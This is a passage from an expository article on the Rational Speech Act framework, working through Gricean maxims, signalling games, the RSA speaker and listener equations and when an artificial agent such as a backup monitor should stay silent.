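# The Rational Speech Act framework as a model of communication between artificial agents

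## Background: reference games, Grice's maxims and messages between machines

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework is a mathematical model of how people choose and interpret words. It treats conversation as a cooperative game between a speaker who knows something and a listener who doesn't. The speaker chooses a message by weighing how well it informs the listener against the effort it takes. The listener infers what the speaker meant by considering why the speaker chose that message over others. Psychologists built the framework to explain human conversation, and computer scientists have since applied it to artificial agents, which also have to decide what to send each other and when to send nothing.

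Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate the idea with three faces that speaker and listener can both see. One face has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. One of the three is the speaker's friend, and she tells the listener, "My friend has glasses." Literally, the sentence fits two of the faces, but people tend to pick the face with glasses and no hat if they know that the only other thing she could have said was "My friend has a hat." That sentence would have identified the face with the hat, so the listener infers from her not saying it that her friend is probably the one without a hat.

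*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form of a reference game. Two players see the same set of objects, the speaker has to describe one of them (the target), and the listener has to guess which. One version uses only three colour swatches, and even there a phrase like "plain blue" can refer to different swatches depending on which others are shown. In RSA, the state is what the speaker knows and the listener doesn't (here, which object is the target). The signals she can send are called utterances or messages, and the full set she chooses from is her alternatives. Semantics covers the literal meaning of a sentence, and pragmatics covers what a listener adds to it from context.

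### Grice's maxims

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the classic account of such inferences in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that a conversation is usually a joint effort with some purpose that both sides accept. His cooperative principle asks each participant to contribute whatever that purpose requires at that point. Under it he placed four groups of more specific rules, the maxims:

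- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack the evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding ambiguity.

Grice's maxims also apply outside conversation. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

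Grice's maxims are most useful for explaining what a speaker means when the speaker appears to break one. In his best-known case, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials. Its reader knows that the teacher could have written more and knew that more was wanted. The reader therefore concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. It depends heavily on what the reader assumes about the writer. If the reader believed that the teacher barely knew the pupil, the same letter would suggest only ignorance. In another of Grice's examples, a man asks where a friend lives, hears "somewhere in the South of France", and concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. The answer gives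 less information than the man needs, but a fuller one would have gone beyond the speaker's evidence.

Grice was less sure about one half of the maxim of quantity, the instruction to say no more than is required. He conceded that a speaker who says too much may only be wasting time, not breaking any rule of cooperation. But surplus detail can raise side issues, and it can mislead a hearer who assumes it must have a point. He also suspected that the maxim of relation would already prevent this, making a separate rule against excess unnecessary. His doubt has held up fairly well. Goodman and Frank point out that helpful speakers in the game of the three faces will often say "glasses and no hat", which is more than a perfect listener would need. They add that this may be quite reasonable if the speaker can't be sure the listener will draw the inference.

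Two other remarks by Grice matter for a mathematical treatment. He framed the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information as effectively as possible, but said this was too narrow because people also talk to influence what others do. He also wanted to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, and not just a habit learned in childhood, though he admitted he wasn't certain this could be shown.

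### Lewis's signalling games

Grice's speakers and hearers already share a language. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how signals come to have meaning in the first place. His example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British troops are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. Paul Revere can't see this, but he must decide whether to go home or raise one of two alarms. The sexton can hang zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. If both men expect no lanterns to mean "staying", one to mean "by land" and two to mean "by sea", Revere does the right thing every time.

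The opposite code, with one lantern for "by sea" and two for "by land", would have worked just as well, so long as both men used it. Lewis called a situation like this a coordination problem, in which several arrangements would serve everyone but everyone has to settle on the same one. On his analysis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to such a problem that persists because nobody gains by departing from it while the others conform. The empty belfry is also part of the code, but it can convey its message only if Revere is confident that the sexton is at his post and would have hung a lantern had there been a reason to.

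*Communication and Representation* (2020) gives a payoff table for a game of this family, with three states and three possible acts. The right act earns each player 5 points in two of the states and 2 points in the third. Suppose the three states are equally likely. A receiver who gets no signal averages at most about 1.7 points a round, by always choosing the act that is right for one of the 5-point states. If the sender gives each state its own signal, the average rises to 4. The sender earns the same as the receiver, so it has an incentive to help.

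That last condition is one of three that Lewis assumed: the players have a common interest, they choose rationally, and the facts of the game are common knowledge. Common knowledge means roughly that each player knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. People seem to be able to signal under weaker conditions. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) had small groups play signalling games and found that they could quickly settle on what the signals meant without explicit agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviour in these experiments fits a model in which more successful strategies become more common, and nobody needs to reason about anybody else's reasoning. This gives some reason to hope that quite simple machines could learn to signal.

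### Prior, posterior and surprisal

Grice described the listener's reasoning in words. Expressing it mathematically takes a few ideas from probability theory, which an example from the tutorial *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* can illustrate. The objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may name one property of the target.

Suppose that, before the speaker says anything, the listener has no reason to favour any of the three objects. Each then has a prior probability (its probability before the evidence) of 1/3. The speaker says "blue". A literal listener, who takes the word at face value, rules out the green square and divides the probability equally between the two remaining objects. The blue square now has a posterior probability (its probability after the evidence) of 1/2.

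The general recipe for getting from one to the other is Bayes' rule. Writing *s* for a state and *u* for an utterance, it is

$$P(s\mid u)=\frac{P(u\mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'}P(u\mid s')\,P(s')}$$

Under this formula, the listener multiplies the prior probability of each state by how likely the utterance would be if that state were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The literal listener uses a crude likelihood of 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it isn't. A more thoughtful listener applies Grice's insight and uses the probability that a sensible speaker would have chosen the word. A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so "blue" is some evidence that the speaker meant the blue square.

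Surprisal measures how unexpected a state is. It is the negative natural logarithm of the state's prior probability, in units called nats. The blue square has a surprisal of −ln(1/3), or about 1.10 nats. A state that was already certain has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the prior probability approaches zero. RSA papers also use the word for the surprise that remains after the message, which for a literal listener who has heard "blue" is −ln(1/2), or about 0.69 nats. To keep the two apart, it helps to call this second quantity, with its sign reversed, the informativity of the utterance.

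### From maxims to numbers

The framework dates from a one-page article in *Science*, *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012). Frank and Goodman observed that there were plenty of high-level theories of how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says, but few successful quantitative predictions. They suspected that notions like "informativeness" and "common knowledge" were hard to formalize, and they defined both for reference games. A word is more informative the fewer objects it fits. For common knowledge they used the listener's prior, which they measured by asking people to bet on the target after hearing a word they didn't know. Bayes' rule combines the two into a probability for each object, and these probabilities closely matched the bets of people who did know the word. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, named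 the approach "rational speech-act theory" and extended it to sentences like "some of the apples are red", from which listeners usually conclude that not all of them are.

RSA mainly adds degrees of confidence to Grice's account. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, contrasts it with the classic treatment of "Alex ate some of the cookies". On the classic view, if the speaker knows the facts and would have said "all" had it been true, the listener concludes that Alex didn't eat them all. If either premise fails, the listener can't draw that conclusion, and the view doesn't allow for being 80 per cent sure. RSA instead gives the conclusion a probability, which depends partly on what the listener already believed about Alex and cookies. This makes RSA easier to refute than an informal theory, because it predicts how strongly people will lean towards an interpretation as well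 as which one they will favour.

Goodman and Frank describe RSA as replacing the maxims with a single value that the speaker tries to maximize. In Degen's account, quality is kept because the speaker doesn't consider literally false utterances, quantity becomes the reward for informing the listener, and part of manner becomes a penalty for costly utterances. Relevance needs an extension that specifies the topic. The basic model is weakest on the half of quantity that troubled Grice, the rule against saying too much, because it penalizes excess only through the cost of the utterance. If messages have no cost, a speaker who follows the basic model has no reason to hold back anything true and informative.

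Degen also says RSA treats language use as one of Lewis's signalling games. But in the standard RSA model both players know the literal meaning of every utterance before they start, whereas signals in Lewis's games, such as the lanterns, have no meaning at first. This difference matters a good deal when the players are machines.

### Three kinds of artificial communicator

Some artificial speakers and listeners are neural networks that learn the regularities of human language from large amounts of text or captioned pictures. The words they learn already have meanings, so a trained network can serve as RSA's literal listener. Fried and colleagues give image captioning as an example. Captioning a picture so that a reader can tell it from several similar ones is a reference game with richer objects.

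Other agents start with no language and invent their signals through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Researchers call this emergent communication, and they call the agents' resulting mapping from situations to messages a protocol. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a typical experiment. A sender network sees two photographs, say of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and emits a single symbol from a fixed alphabet. A receiver network sees the symbol and the same photographs in random order, and picks one. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward. After many rounds they communicate well, although nobody tells them what any symbol should mean.

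Networks trained on this game can communicate well, but not necessarily in anything like words. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2018 experiment in which Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the game with photographs from about 500 categories of object, then tested the trained networks on blobs of random visual noise. The networks did nearly as well on the noise as on the photographs, so their symbols didn't mean "dog" or "car". More likely, they encoded some shallow comparison between the two images, such as which was brighter. RSA starts from literal meanings, which would be hard to write down for a protocol like that.

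The messages in the photograph game are also cheap talk, which in game theory means that they affect the payoffs only through what the receiver does next. The reward depends on where the receiver points, not on the message, so staying silent does not in itself increase the sender's reward.

The third kind of agent is a large language model that works with other models by exchanging text. These models inherit human words and meanings from their training. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) compares them with agents that learn numeric messages through reinforcement learning, and notes that text has the practical advantage that a human supervisor can read it without decoding it. The same work describes a hybrid by Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), who trained agents to produce and interpret human-defined descriptions of what they observed. Those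 agents worked better with new partners than agents with an invented code did.

Language models can also communicate without text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys methods for passing internal numerical states directly from one model to another. These messages draw on what the models learned from human language, but they contain no words, so RSA has no ready-made list of utterances and literal meanings to work with.

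## How the speaker picks an informative message and the listener interprets it

RSA starts with a list of utterances and their literal meanings. It then uses three equations to describe a literal listener (L0), a pragmatic speaker (S1) who tries to inform that listener, and a pragmatic listener (L1) who interprets what that speaker says. The blue square, blue circle and green square introduced earlier can illustrate all three equations. The speaker says one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Initially, each object is equally likely to be the target and the utterance cost of every word is zero.

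### The literal listener

$$L_0(s\mid u)\propto [\![u]\!](s)\,P(s)$$

As before, *s* is a state, *u* is an utterance and *P*(*s*) is the state's prior probability. The double brackets denote literal meaning, so ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if *u* is true of *s* and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

For "blue", this gives the familiar even split between the two blue objects. The other words work the same way:

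| L0 hears | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Degen describes L0, the literal listener, as a "dummy" component that ties the later reasoning to literal meaning. The model doesn't require such a listener to exist. Goodman and Frank add that L0 prevents an infinite regress, in which the speaker thinks about a listener who thinks about a speaker, and so on.

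### The pragmatic speaker

$$S_1(u\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s\mid u)-C(u)]\big)$$

The speaker knows the state *s* and chooses an utterance *u*. The utterance's informativity, log L0(*s*|*u*), is the natural logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state. Its utility, the overall value of saying it, is its informativity minus its cost, *C*(*u*). A soft-max rule uses the exponential function to turn utilities into positive weights, so that better utterances become more probable without becoming certain. The rationality parameter α (alpha) sets how strongly the speaker favours the better utterances.

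Suppose the target is the blue circle. "Circle" would make the literal listener certain of the target, so its informativity is log 1 = 0. "Blue" would lead the listener to give the target a probability of 1/2, so its informativity is log(1/2), or about −0.69. "Green" and "square" are false of the target, so their informativity is log 0, or minus infinity, and their weight is zero. With α at 1, "circle" has a weight of 1 and "blue" a weight of 1/2, so the speaker says "circle" two times in three.

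| S1 at α = 1, wanting to convey | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When utterances have no cost, the weight of an utterance is L0(*s*|*u*) raised to the power α. At α = 4 the weight of "blue" for the blue circle falls to 1/16, and the speaker says "circle" about 94 per cent of the time. As α approaches 0 she picks any true word with equal probability, and as it approaches infinity she always picks the most informative one. The value of α affects how hard she tries to be informative and economical, but a false utterance has zero probability at any α. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) connects this with the special status that Grice gave to truthfulness.

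### Why informativity is a logarithm

One practical reason for the logarithm is that a soft-max rule responds only to differences between utilities, and a difference between two logarithms corresponds to a ratio between two probabilities. Raising the listener's confidence in the truth from 1/4 to 1/2 therefore adds as much utility as raising it from 1/2 to 1, about 0.69 nats. A cost that every word shares has no effect, because it changes all the utilities by the same amount.

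A better reason is that the logarithm follows from a simple goal. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, derive it by assuming that the speaker wants the listener's beliefs to end up as close as possible to her own. They measure the gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The utility of an utterance is minus that gap:

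$$-\sum_s P_S(s)\,\log\frac{P_S(s)}{L_0(s\mid u)}$$

where *P*<sub>S</sub>(*s*) is the speaker's own probability for each state. If she knows the state, her probability is 1 for that state and 0 for the rest. Every other term in the sum vanishes, and log L0(*s*|*u*) is what remains.

The longer formula also covers speakers who aren't sure of the state. Suppose the speaker has seen that the target is blue but hasn't seen its shape, and thinks a square and a circle are equally likely. Hearing "blue" would give the literal listener the same beliefs as the speaker, so the gap is zero. "Circle" would rule out the blue square, which the speaker considers possible, so the gap would be infinite and she can only say "blue".

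Scontras and colleagues describe an alternative in which the speaker draws one state at random from her beliefs and then picks a true and informative word for that state. They conclude from the published predictions that Goodman and Stuhlmüller used this version in their 2013 work on "some" and "all". It saves calculation when there are many states, but the speaker asserts things she doesn't know. In the example, at α = 1, more than half of what she says names a shape she hasn't seen. Anyone programming an agent to report uncertain observations therefore has good reason to prefer the longer formula.

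### The pragmatic listener

$$L_1(s\mid u)\propto S_1(u\mid s)\,P(s)$$

The pragmatic listener interprets "blue" using Bayes' rule, with the probabilities in the "blue" column of the speaker's table as the likelihood. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior of 1/3 gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for the blue square and 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 for the blue circle. Dividing by their total of 5/18 gives probabilities of 0.60 for the blue square and 0.40 for the blue circle. The literal listener assigned 0.50 to each, and the shift toward the blue square is the implicature.

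At α = 4 the speaker says "blue" for the blue circle only one time in 17. The listener's probability for the blue square becomes (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/17), or about 0.89. For any α, as long as words are free and the objects equally likely, the result is

$$L_1(\text{blue square}\mid\text{"blue"})=\frac{1+2^{\alpha}}{3+2^{\alpha}}$$

This equals 1/2 at α = 0, where there is no implicature, and approaches 1 as α grows. Here α is the listener's assumption about how carefully the speaker chooses her words, so a listener who overestimates it will infer too much from what she says.

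Unequal priors can outweigh the implicature. Suppose the blue circle has a prior of 0.6 and each square has a prior of 0.2. If L0 still treats the objects as equally likely, then at α = 1 the pragmatic listener who hears "blue" assigns a probability of 0.33 to the blue square and 0.67 to the blue circle. The circle is the better guess, but a literal listener with the same priors would assign the blue square only 0.25. Scontras and colleagues recommend measuring the implicature by this shift between the literal and pragmatic probabilities, because the most probable interpretation also depends on what the listener already believed.

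RSA models differ on whether L0 uses the priors. *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* notes that Frank and Goodman's original model gave them only to L1. The choice can reverse the implicature. If L0 also expects the blue circle, "blue" is already a fairly good way to convey it, while "square" becomes the better word for the blue square. The probability that the pragmatic listener assigns to the blue square on hearing "blue" then drops to 0.21, below the literal listener's 0.25. With equal priors, the two versions agree.

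### Adding a cost

Suppose "circle" now costs 1 nat, perhaps because it is slow to transmit, and the other words still cost nothing. At α = 1, the weight of "circle" for the blue circle falls from 1 to *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.37, while "blue" keeps its weight of 0.5. The speaker therefore says "blue" for the blue circle 58 per cent of the time, up from 33 per cent. When the listener hears "blue", the probability it assigns to the blue square is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.58), or about 0.46, so the blue circle is slightly more likely.

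| Cost of "circle" in nats | L1's probability for the blue square on hearing "blue", α = 1 | The same, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

"Circle" is 0.69 nats more informative than "blue". If its extra cost is below 0.69, a speaker who means the circle will tend to say "circle", so hearing "blue" is evidence against the circle. If the extra cost is above 0.69, that speaker will tend to say "blue", so hearing "blue" is evidence for the circle. Raising α strengthens the inference in both cases.

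Papers write the cost term differently. Goodman and Frank add it to the informativity, so a costly utterance needs a negative number in their version. A more important difference is whether α multiplies the cost. Here it does, on the view that a more rational speaker is also more careful about effort. Scontras and colleagues describe a variant in which the extra term stands for how easily a word comes to mind. Being more rational shouldn't make a speaker favour whatever comes to mind first, so they leave that term outside α:

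$$S_1(u\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\log L_0(s\mid u)-C(u)\big)$$

At α = 1 the two versions are identical. At α = 4, with a cost of 1 nat on "circle", the variant gives the blue square a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.39, which changes the preferred interpretation. Using one paper's cost value in another paper's equation can therefore reverse a prediction.

### Deeper recursion and iterated best response

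The reasoning can continue past L1. A second speaker, S2, treats L1 as her audience, a second listener, L2, interprets S2, and so on:

$$S_t(u\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_{t-1}(s\mid u)-C(u)]\big),\qquad L_t(s\mid u)\propto S_t(u\mid s)\,P(s)$$

In the example with equal priors and no penalty on any word, further rounds at α = 1 have little effect. The listener's probability for the blue square on hearing "blue" rises from 0.60 to 0.64 to 0.65 and converges to 2/3. Even in the limit, a speaker who means the blue circle still says "blue" a quarter of the time. At α = 4, the listener's probability passes 0.999 in the second round.

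Extra rounds seemed at first to be reliably useful. *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model* (Yuan, Monroe and colleagues, 2018) studied the case where α is 1, words take no effort to produce and all states are equally likely. Each step of the recursion then only rescales the table of truth values, alternately making its rows and its columns add up to 1. The researchers generated 200 random tables at each of several sizes, with a probability of 0.1 that any given word was true of any given state, and ran up to 50 rounds. Speaker and listener understood each other better with every extra round, though most of the improvement came in the first few. They did better still when both considered only their few most likely options at each step, because this moved them faster towards one word per state. Keeping two options worked better than keeping one, since agents who keep only one can settle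 on codes that don't match.

Iterated best response (IBR) is similar to RSA, but the speaker and listener always make their best choice. The IBR speaker is the limit of the RSA speaker as α goes to infinity. In the example, she always says "circle" for the blue circle and "green" for the green square, and she chooses evenly between "blue" and "square" for the blue square. A listener who hears "blue" is then certain that she means the blue square. Degen and Franke point out that standard IBR predicts such choices categorically, whereas RSA predicts how often people will make them.

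IBR also requires the listener to settle on one interpretation, and raising α in the speaker's equation doesn't add that requirement. In the blog post *RSA vs IBR*, Schwarz finds it hard to justify. Suppose it is known that at least one student passed, and a speaker who picks any true sentence at random says "some passed". The listener should then be 2/3 confident that not all passed. An IBR listener has to interpret the sentence as "not all", but someone who is only 2/3 confident wouldn't treat that as settled and would refuse to bet on it at poor enough odds. An RSA listener stays 2/3 confident. If the next speaker always makes her best choice, she says "all" whenever it is true, so the listener after that can be certain that "some" means "not all". RSA therefore reaches the same interpretation as IBR one round later.

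An infinite α also differs from a very high one. With an infinite α, the speaker always makes her best choice, so she may never send some messages. If the listener receives one of these anyway, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the modeller has to decide what the listener will believe. With a finite α, every true message has some chance of being sent, so the problem doesn't arise. Schwarz shows that the modeller's decision can determine the result. In his RSA version of an IBR account of "you may do A or B", listeners conclude that both are allowed, but only under one particular assumption about a message the speaker would never send. The effect would disappear with any finite α, however high.

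### What the recursion optimizes

It is natural to suppose that agents who keep reasoning about each other must communicate better and better. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that this needn't happen. What each step of the recursion can't reduce is a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{G}_\alpha = H(U\mid S)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log L(s\mid u)-C(u)\big]$$

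The first term is the speaker's conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable her utterance is to somebody who already knows the state. It is zero if she always uses the same word for the same state, and highest if she chooses at random. The second term is α times the expected utility, which is the utility averaged over states and the speaker's choices.

The proof shows that the soft-max speaker maximizes the sum when the listener is fixed, and that the listener who follows Bayes' rule maximizes it when the speaker is fixed. Each update therefore raises the sum or leaves it unchanged. The listener's update doesn't affect the speaker's entropy, so it can't lower expected utility. The speaker's update can lower expected utility, but only if her entropy rises enough to offset the loss.

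The smallest possible game shows this happening. Take two equally likely states and two free words, and a literal listener who gives 0.9 to the state each word fits better and 0.1 to the other. In this game each round raises the odds of the better-fitting state to the power α. At α = 2 they go from 9 to 1 up to 81 to 1. At α = 0.5 they fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and then to about 1.7 to 1. The figures for α = 0.5, in nats, are as follows:

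| Speaker and listener | Speaker's entropy | Expected utility | Sum, with utility multiplied by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 with L0 | 0.562 | −0.655 | 0.235 |
| S1 with L1 | 0.562 | −0.562 | 0.281 |
| S2 with L1 | 0.657 | −0.690 | 0.312 |
| S2 with L2 | 0.657 | −0.657 | 0.328 |

The sum rises at every step, but expected utility rises only when the listener updates. It falls when the speaker updates, and is lower after two full rounds than after one.

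Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that α = 1 is the dividing line in games with equal priors, no penalty for using any word, as many words as states, and no word entirely false of any state. Below 1, the sum is highest when the speaker chooses words at random and conveys nothing, and above 1 it is highest when the speaker uses a perfect code with one word for each state. If some words are strictly false of some states, as in ordinary RSA, the speaker can't become completely uninformative, but in their simulation agents with α below 1 still ended with lower expected utility than agents with α at 1 or above. When some words carry a larger penalty than others, the value of α at which conveying nothing stops being optimal can move above 1, though not below it. These results also explain why Yuan and colleagues saw steady improvement, since they ran all their simulations at α = 1, starting from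 truth tables with many zeros.

The value of α determines whether further reasoning raises or lowers the agents' expected utility. *Emergence of Pragmatic Reasoning from Least-Effort Optimization*, a two-page companion paper by Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, shows expected utility rising with recursion depth when α is 2 and falling when α is about 0.955. Researchers had often treated a higher α and deeper recursion as substitutes, and in the two-word game they sometimes are, since two rounds at α = 2 produce the same listener as one round at α = 4. But somebody building a machine that reasons this way can't assume that more rounds will make up for a low α.

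Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret high entropy as low effort, since choosing words precisely takes work. That seems doubtful for software, where always sending the same message is easier than choosing one at random. Their alternative model, RD-RSA, avoids this problem by measuring effort as the mutual information between states and utterances, which is how much the choice of utterance depends on the state. The model comes from rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory on how far a message can be compressed before it stops being good enough. The only change to the equations is that the speaker multiplies each utterance's weight by how often she used it overall in the previous round.

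The two models differ most clearly when the speaker has a word that is true of everything, such as "friend" in a game where every face belongs to a friend. At α = 0.5, the ordinary RSA speaker uses all its words almost equally often, which tells the listener very little. The RD-RSA speaker always says "friend". Both models fit one set of human judgements from a reference game about equally well, with correlations of 0.98 for RSA and 0.97 for RD-RSA, so that experiment doesn't show which is better. But RD-RSA's measure of effort seems more natural for machines that use resources to send each bit.

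### What the modeller has to supply

The equations don't specify which utterances the speaker considers, and this choice can change the listener's interpretation. Suppose the speaker may also say "blue square", at no cost. At α = 1 she now says plain "blue" for the blue square only a quarter of the time, and a listener who hears it gives the blue square a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.60. If the longer phrase costs 1 nat, the probability rises to 0.52. In experiments, the alternatives are usually the buttons on the screen. Scontras and colleagues report that RSA researchers have no agreed method for choosing them outside experiments. The set must include at least one true utterance for every state, and it may include a null utterance, which stands for saying nothing. Neural speakers can produce too many sentences to list, so they need a way to generate a short list of candidates.

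The modeller also has to supply the literal meanings. A message is usually either true or false of a state, but the equations work equally well with degrees of fit between 0 and 1. A roughly blue scarf could then count as 0.7 blue. The modeller can get the priors by asking people how likely each state is. Where that isn't practical, Scontras and colleagues suggest trying several priors to see whether the prediction still holds.

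Costs are often based on length, in words, syllables or characters. The model subtracts them from informativity, which is measured in nats, so somebody must decide how many nats to assign to a syllable or a second of delay. That decision can change how the listener interprets a message. In the example, "blue" changed its meaning when the cost of "circle" passed 0.69 nats.

Most models stop the rounds of reasoning at L1. Scontras and colleagues see no independent way to set α, so researchers usually fit it to data, and most models use values between 0 and 20. A negative α would mean that the speaker prefers her worst options. If a model gives sensible predictions only with a negative α, Scontras and colleagues advise checking whether the model has the right states and utterances.

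## When the speaker should say nothing, and what silence tells the listener

RSA represents the speaker's option to say nothing by adding a null utterance, written ∅, to the alternatives. It is true in every state and has zero cost. Scontras and colleagues consider this addition plausible wherever a speaker might not want to say anything. The equations from the previous section then determine when silence is the speaker's best choice and what the listener should conclude from it.

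### When a message is worth its cost

Suppose a monitoring program checks a nightly backup and can tell its operator "the backup worked" or "the backup failed". Backups work 95 per cent of the time, and the operator knows this. A literal listener who hears nothing can't rule anything out, so it keeps its prior beliefs, and L0(*s*|∅) = *P*(*s*). Since silence is free, its utility is log *P*(*s*), which is minus the surprisal of the state. A message *u* has a utility of log L0(*s*|*u*) − *C*(*u*). Speaking is therefore better than silence when

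$$\log L_0(s\mid u)-\log P(s) > C(u)$$

The left-hand side is the message's gain, the number of nats by which it improves on what the listener would have believed anyway. An unambiguous message makes L0 certain of the true state, so log L0(*s*|*u*) is zero and the condition becomes

$$-\log P(s) > C(u)$$

An unambiguous message is worth sending only if the surprisal of the state exceeds the cost of the message. Suppose each of the monitor's messages costs 0.5 nats. A failure has a surprisal of 3.00 nats, so the monitor should report it. A success has a surprisal of only 0.05 nats, so the monitor should send nothing. If it follows this rule exactly, it sends a message about one night in twenty. Whether agents trained by reward learn to behave this way is an empirical question.

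Equivalently, silence is better whenever the prior probability of the state is above *e*<sup>−*C*</sup>, which is 0.61 for a cost of 0.5 nats and 0.37 for a cost of 1. For a cost of 3 it is slightly below 0.05, so the monitor wouldn't report even a failure, however much damage the failure might do, because the only benefit the rule counts is accurate beliefs. A speaker who cared about the operator's actions would report a damaging failure anyway, and would keep quiet about surprising news that wouldn't change what the operator did.

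With a finite α the threshold is gradual. If the state has one unambiguous message, the speaker stays silent with probability

$$S_1(\varnothing\mid s)=\frac{P(s)^{\alpha}}{P(s)^{\alpha}+e^{-\alpha C(u)}}$$

| Prior probability of the state | Surprisal in nats | Chance of silence, α = 1 | Chance of silence, α = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
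| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.08 | less than 0.0000001 |

At α = 1 the monitor would still report 39 per cent of its successes and omit 8 per cent of its failures. At α = 7 it would report about 4 per cent of its successes and nearly every failure.

### Why a true message can't mislead a literal listener

Only cost can make silence the better choice for this speaker. To see why, let *T*(*u*) be the total prior probability of all the states in which *u* is true. L0 keeps those states, discards the rest and rescales, so for any state in which *u* is true,

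$$L_0(s\mid u)=\frac{P(s)}{T(u)}$$

*T*(*u*) is a probability, so it is at most 1, and L0(*s*|*u*) is at least *P*(*s*) whenever *u* is true in *s*. A true message therefore never lowers the literal listener's belief in the true state, and it leaves that belief unchanged only if the message is true in every state the listener considers possible. If messages are free, a truthful speaker never strictly prefers silence to a true message, and she is indifferent between them only when the message is uninformative.

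The formula also gives the gain of any true message, ambiguous or not, as −log *T*(*u*), the surprisal of the message being true. Among the blue square, the blue circle and the green square, "blue" is true of two objects, so it gains ln(3/2), or 0.41 nats, whichever blue object the speaker means. "Circle" is true of only one, so it gains ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If every word costs 0.5 nats, "circle" is worth saying and "blue" isn't.

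A speaker who isn't sure of the state can use the same test if she aims to bring the listener's beliefs close to her own and considers only messages that are true in every state she thinks possible. If she knows no more than the listener, every such message has a *T*(*u*) of 1 and a gain of zero, so she should stay silent if speaking has any cost.

The proof requires every message to be either true or false, and it can fail when messages fit by degrees. Suppose a teal scarf and a navy scarf are equally likely targets, and "blue" fits teal to degree 0.3 and navy to degree 0.9. A literal listener who hears "blue" lowers the probability that the target is the teal scarf from 0.5 to 0.25, so a speaker who means that scarf would do better to say nothing, even if speaking took no effort.

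A pragmatic listener has no such protection, even when messages are either true or false. At α = 4, with no penalty on any word, a listener who hears "blue" lowers its belief in the blue circle from 0.33 to 0.11, even though the word is true of it. Silence would be no better, because the listener interprets that too.

### What the listener can conclude from silence

L1 interprets the null utterance as it would any other:

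$$L_1(s\mid\varnothing)\propto S_1(\varnothing\mid s)\,P(s)$$

At α = 1 and a cost of 0.5 nats, the monitor is silent after 61 per cent of successful backups and 7.6 per cent of failed ones, so silence is about eight times as likely after a success. Silence raises the operator's odds in favour of success, initially 19 to 1, to about 152 to 1, and the probability from 0.95 to 0.993. At α = 7 the odds after silence would be about 700 million to 1. The monitor would send a message on fewer than one night in ten, and the operator would still be almost certain every night whether the backup had succeeded.

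Silence doesn't always indicate the state that was most likely beforehand. When the three coloured objects are equally likely and each word carries a penalty of 0.5 nats, the speaker has a word worth saying for the blue circle and the green square, but not for the blue square. Hearing nothing should therefore raise the listener's probability for the blue square from 0.33 to 0.40 at α = 1, and to 0.94 at α = 7.

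### When silence may have another cause

The operator can draw these conclusions only if the monitor knew the result and any message would have arrived. Perhaps the check never ran, or the network dropped the message. Let *q* be the chance that the operator would hear nothing for some such reason, whatever the state of the backup. Then

$$P(\text{nothing heard}\mid s)=q+(1-q)\,S_1(\varnothing\mid s)$$

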